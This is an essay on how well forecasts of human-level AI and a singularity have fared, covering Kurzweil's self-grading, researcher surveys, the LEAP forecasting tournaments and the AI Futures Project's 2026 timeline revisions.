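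Vinge's most accurate forecast was about how the software would be developed. He expected "lots of false starts and experimentation", and imagined researchers explaining afterwards that they had been "just tweaking some parameters". People in the AI industry often say that models are grown rather than engineered. Companies train a model by automatically adjusting billions of numbers, rather than writing out rules for its behaviour, and then test it to find out what it can do.

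He also predicted that if no singularity was coming, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because nobody would be able to automate enough of the design work. Processor clock speeds did stall in about 2005, but chipmakers put more processors on each chip, and computing power per dollar kept rising.

A symptom is useful evidence only if it is more likely when a singularity is coming than when it isn't. Better software would automate some skilled work in either case. Mass unemployment would be stronger evidence, but an intelligence explosion could begin inside a few AI companies before most employers had changed anything, so the absence of mass unemployment is only weak evidence against one.

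### Always fifteen to twenty-five years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) systematically tested Platt's complaint about moving dates in *How We're Predicting AI*. They used 257 predictions about AI, made from the 1950s onwards, that two researchers had gathered from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with human-level abilities. They reduced each of the 95 to a single median date and compared it with the year of the prediction.

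The most common prediction in the study was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. The study found no support for the joke that people predict AI will arrive just before they die. It concluded that experts contradicted one another widely, and that their predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had failed.

The comparison with non-experts turned out to be a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, found that the published data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. The column that Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, and "expert authority" was one of the methods. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error. When AI Impacts grouped the predictors by occupation, people working specifically on human-level AI tended to expect it sooner than other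 AI researchers did. That doesn't show they were more accurate, since people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to choose to work on it.

The clustering did not depend on that column. The clustering suggests that the dates reflect what people find comfortable to predict, perhaps because twenty years is soon enough to interest people but too far off for a wrong forecast to embarrass the forecaster. If people in every decade say "about twenty years", they will all be wrong until the last two decades before the event, and then they will be right despite knowing no more than their predecessors. So the clustering is a reason to give such dates little weight, but not a reason to think that the event will come later or never.

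### How Kurzweil marks himself

Kurzweil made far more dated predictions than Vinge. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. Counting the first two groups as successes, he claimed a success rate of 86 per cent.

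In 2013, Stuart Armstrong organised an independent check in which volunteers judged 172 statements from the chapter on 2009. They rated about two-fifths true or weakly true, and slightly more false or weakly false. When he repeated the exercise in 2020 with the predictions for 2019, the volunteers judged more than half to be plainly false.

The scores differ mainly because Kurzweil reads his predictions more generously. He predicted that a supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion calculations a second by 2009, but the fastest machine that year performed less than 2 quadrillion. He replied to critics that Google's whole network of computers was a supercomputer and could reach that speed. He also predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by dictation. Dictation software existed by then, but people still typed most of what they wrote. A judge who asks whether the technology existed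 will give him more credit than one who asks whether people used it as he predicted.

Neither score measures how difficult the predictions were. Someone who predicts a hundred things that everyone expects can get 95 right without any foresight, so a fair test would compare Kurzweil with other people forecasting the same things in 1999.

Kurzweil's best-known remaining prediction is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. Armstrong and Sotala use it as an example of a forecast that anyone can check as it stands, but the result depends on which version of the test is used. Turing expected that by about 2000 a computer could fool an average questioner 30 per cent of the time in a five-minute conversation. In an experiment reported in 2025, people who had chatted for five minutes with both a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 picked the machine as the human 73 per cent of the time. By Turing's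 standard, his own forecast was roughly 25 years too early and Kurzweil's was slightly too late. Kurzweil's 2002 bet on the question with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, however, requires two-hour interviews and is still open.

### Asking thousands of researchers

Published predictions are a biased sample, because someone who thinks AI is near has more reason to write about it. Surveys try to avoid this bias. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median estimate of a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence would be developed around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. But many of the respondents came from Müller and Bostrom's own conferences.

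AI Impacts has tried harder to avoid this problem in its four surveys. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that her team writes to every author it can reach from a set of leading AI conferences and journals, keeps the invitation vague and pays people to take part. In 2023, 2,778 people responded, 15 per cent of those it contacted. For the latest round, the Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got a 10 per cent response. Researchers answered that survey in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026.

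In the survey, one random group of respondents estimated when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Another estimated when all occupations will become fully automatable. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reaches a 50% probability.

| Survey taken | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
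| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The two columns differ by at least half a century in every round, though they should be nearly the same, because machines that can do every task can do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that the later dates allow for the time needed to adopt the technology. But respondents are told to consider what is feasible and ignore adoption. It seems more likely that they picture something different when they think about jobs than when they think about tasks. People also tend to imply later dates when they say how likely the event is within a given number of years than when they name the year when it becomes 50 per cent likely.

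Survey forecasts also depend on analysts' choices. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. An analyst fits a curve to each respondent's pairs, then combines the curves into one. Beyond a respondent's last pair, the curve depends on the type of formula the analyst picked, so a median in the next century partly reflects that choice.

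The comparison over time is more reliable because the questions have barely changed. The forecast date for AI to do every task moved 19 years earlier over eight years. It hardly moved before 2022, and 12 of the 19 years came between 2022 and 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, noted that the forecast wait had shortened from 45 years to 37 since 2016, but six years of that reduction were just time passing.

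All three revisions went in the same direction. A consistent forecaster can't expect to revise in a particular direction, because anyone who expects to move a date earlier next year should move it now. Three revisions are a small sample, but they suggest that researchers were slow to react to what they were seeing.

The survey's response rate of 10 per cent may have biased its results. AI Impacts found that people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied less often than average and expected machines to overtake people sooner. Portfolio reports that the survey probably also under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. Both gaps could make the forecast dates too late. A bigger problem is that building AI and forecasting it take different skills, and Grace herself recommends treating the answers as rough estimates.

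### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasting tournaments test that skill more directly by asking many questions that will soon have answers. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people who did exceptionally well in earlier tournaments. In the spring of 2026 it asked about artificial general intelligence, defined as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work for no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median date as 2050 and the superforecasters' as 2047.

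Those dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert thought this 80 per cent likely. So the experts' probability for 2050 is roughly 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5) rather than 50.

An earlier LEAP result shows how easily people misread such figures. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match. An expert could answer 23 per cent while being certain that those panel members would be wrong. The institute corrected the wording after readers complained.

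Todd took part in LEAP, and in October 2026 he compared many recent forecasts, including his own, with what had happened. The last three rows of the table come from other sources and show forecasts of faster progress than occurred.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 32% solved by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
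| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems (AI researchers surveyed in 2024) | about 2054 | September 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software (*AI 2027*) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
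| The same test (a 2025 forecasting survey) | 88% by the end of 2025 | 81% |
| OpenAI worth $500 billion (*AI 2027*) | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The largest error was on mathematics. Researchers who published at the top AI conferences were wrong by about 28 years on a forecast made less than two years earlier. Todd had given the mathematics milestone a 7 per cent chance of being reached by the end of 2027. Of the groups he compared, he thinks only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and only slightly. Things they predicted for six months ahead tended to take six to eighteen months.

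Most of these forecasts were about tests and revenue, though. Forecasters mostly expected little change in the wider economy by now, and they were right. A singularity would require both greater AI capabilities and rapid change outside the companies that make AI, and recent forecasts have underestimated only the capabilities.

### Ten probabilities multiplied together

Another way to forecast is to break an event into steps and multiply their probabilities. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) applies this method to AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. The paper was an entry in a competition whose judges put the chance of such AI by 2043 at between about 10 and 45 per cent. Each probability in the paper assumes that the steps before it have succeeded.

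| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
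| Depressions do not derail it | 95% |

The ten probabilities multiply to 0.4 per cent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Their steps average about 64 per cent, but even ten steps at 80 per cent each would give only 11 per cent.

Critics of this method object that the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI speeds up research of every kind. If it does, each of ten steps has a 95 per cent chance of success, and if it doesn't, each has a 50 per cent chance. The average chance for any one step is then 54.5 per cent, and multiplying ten of those together gives 0.2 per cent. But the true chance that all ten succeed is about 6 per cent, nearly all of it from the case where research speeds up. Someone who assumes that the first nine steps succeeded should therefore be almost sure that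 research has sped up, and should give the tenth step about a 94 per cent chance.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they adjusted for this problem. They assume, for example, that a world close to transformative AI would build chip factories much faster than today's world does. Some of their adjustments go the other way, because they think such a world would also be more likely to regulate AI or go to war over it. The method is valid if the adjustments are large enough, but people find it hard to judge the tenth step as though the first nine had really succeeded.

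A list can also contain too many steps. When an author splits one requirement into two, each part has to have a probability below one, and the product is often lower than a single estimate would have been. Here, though, dropping the last five rows raises the answer only to 1.1 per cent. The low answer comes mostly from the first five rows, especially the 16 per cent for running costs, so a critic has to dispute those estimates.

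The forecast is also less informative about a singularity than its title suggests. An AI that could do the work of the best AI researchers for $1,000 an hour, without any robots, would not meet the definition but might be enough to start an intelligence explosion.

### The dates that moved in 2026

The forecasts that changed most in 2026 came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its scenario put an intelligence explosion in 2027, but that year was never the group's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's authors, explains that 2027 was the most likely year for Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader. His median had already moved to 2028, and other team members' medians were later still. The most likely year often comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of later dates.

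*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that the quantities it could measure had progressed at about 65 per cent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this to about 75 per cent with later data. Like Kurzweil, they were grading their own predictions, but most of the predictions they graded were numerical, they published a spreadsheet of the results, and they concluded that progress had been slower than in their scenario.

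| When | What the group forecast |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | A new model put superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo said "around 2030" for his own forecast. |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. |
| August 2026 | Dates became slightly earlier. |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. |

The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported the December forecast as a delay to the "doom timeline". By April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved the dates earlier again. For the August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added methods based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. One reason was that nobody knew how long a task an AI would have to be able to complete before it could replace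 a company's programmers.

The November change was much larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that everyone who worked on the update now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define its arrival roughly as the point where a company would rather have AI researchers and no people than the best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

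Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence was METR's report on Anthropic. METR's researchers estimated that the company's AI was advancing about twice as fast as it had in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI had caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a figure that high by November was less than 4 per cent.

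The group's model gave a 4 per cent chance to something that seems to have happened, so either the model or the measurement may be wrong. The group mostly concluded that the model was. It then tried several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them rely on data from the same company. If METR's lowest figure is right, AI's contribution is a speed-up of only about 1.2 times, and there is much less to explain.

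Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to check which figure is right. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even among people who worry about AI catastrophe, most think the extreme risks are probably a few years away, and that nobody should regard them as inevitable.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thinks the group moved in the right direction but too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He was more surprised that other people were surprised. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he points out that the companies had been describing this kind of acceleration for months, and says forecasters should have moved their dates when they heard it.

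Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, rejects the trend itself. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real work. Other results also show a large gap. In May, METR's benchmark put Claude Mythos Preview's success rate at 80 per cent on tasks of about three hours, but in October OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but it supports Naam's claim that benchmarks overstate practical ability. It is weaker evidence about the speed of progress, since OpenAI's success rate had doubled in seven months.

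### What would count as a miss

If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, that would be only moderate evidence against the view of Lifland and his colleagues. For example, if they gave one a 60 per cent chance of arriving by then and a rival gave it 10 per cent, its absence would be 2.25 times as likely on the rival's view as on theirs (90 divided by 40), whereas its arrival would be six times as likely on theirs.

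It may be hard to tell whether the forecast came true, for two reasons. First, it assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a pause by the leading companies would leave it untested, and people would argue about whether a brief or partial pause was substantial. Second, it depends on whether a company would prefer to dismiss all its researchers. A company is unlikely to do so just to test the forecast, so someone would have to judge its preference. The group could resolve much of this now by naming a judge and saying how long a pause must last to count as substantial.

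The forecast of a 2027 arrival can also be checked before the deadline, because it implies that AI's contribution will keep growing. If METR returned to Anthropic in mid-2027 and found the speed-up still at about 1.7 times, the case for 2027 would be much weaker.

The size of past revisions gives a rough minimum for how uncertain a date is. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 after one report, and the forecast from the survey of AI researchers moved by 12 years between two rounds. The next revision will probably be about as large and could go in either direction, as the AI Futures Project's revisions did within a single year.

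A missed date does not show that the event will never happen. In 1957 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. By 1967 he was clearly wrong, and a sceptic could have doubted that it would ever happen. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. In 1967, nobody could have judged from Simon's record whether a computer champion would take longer than he expected or never come.
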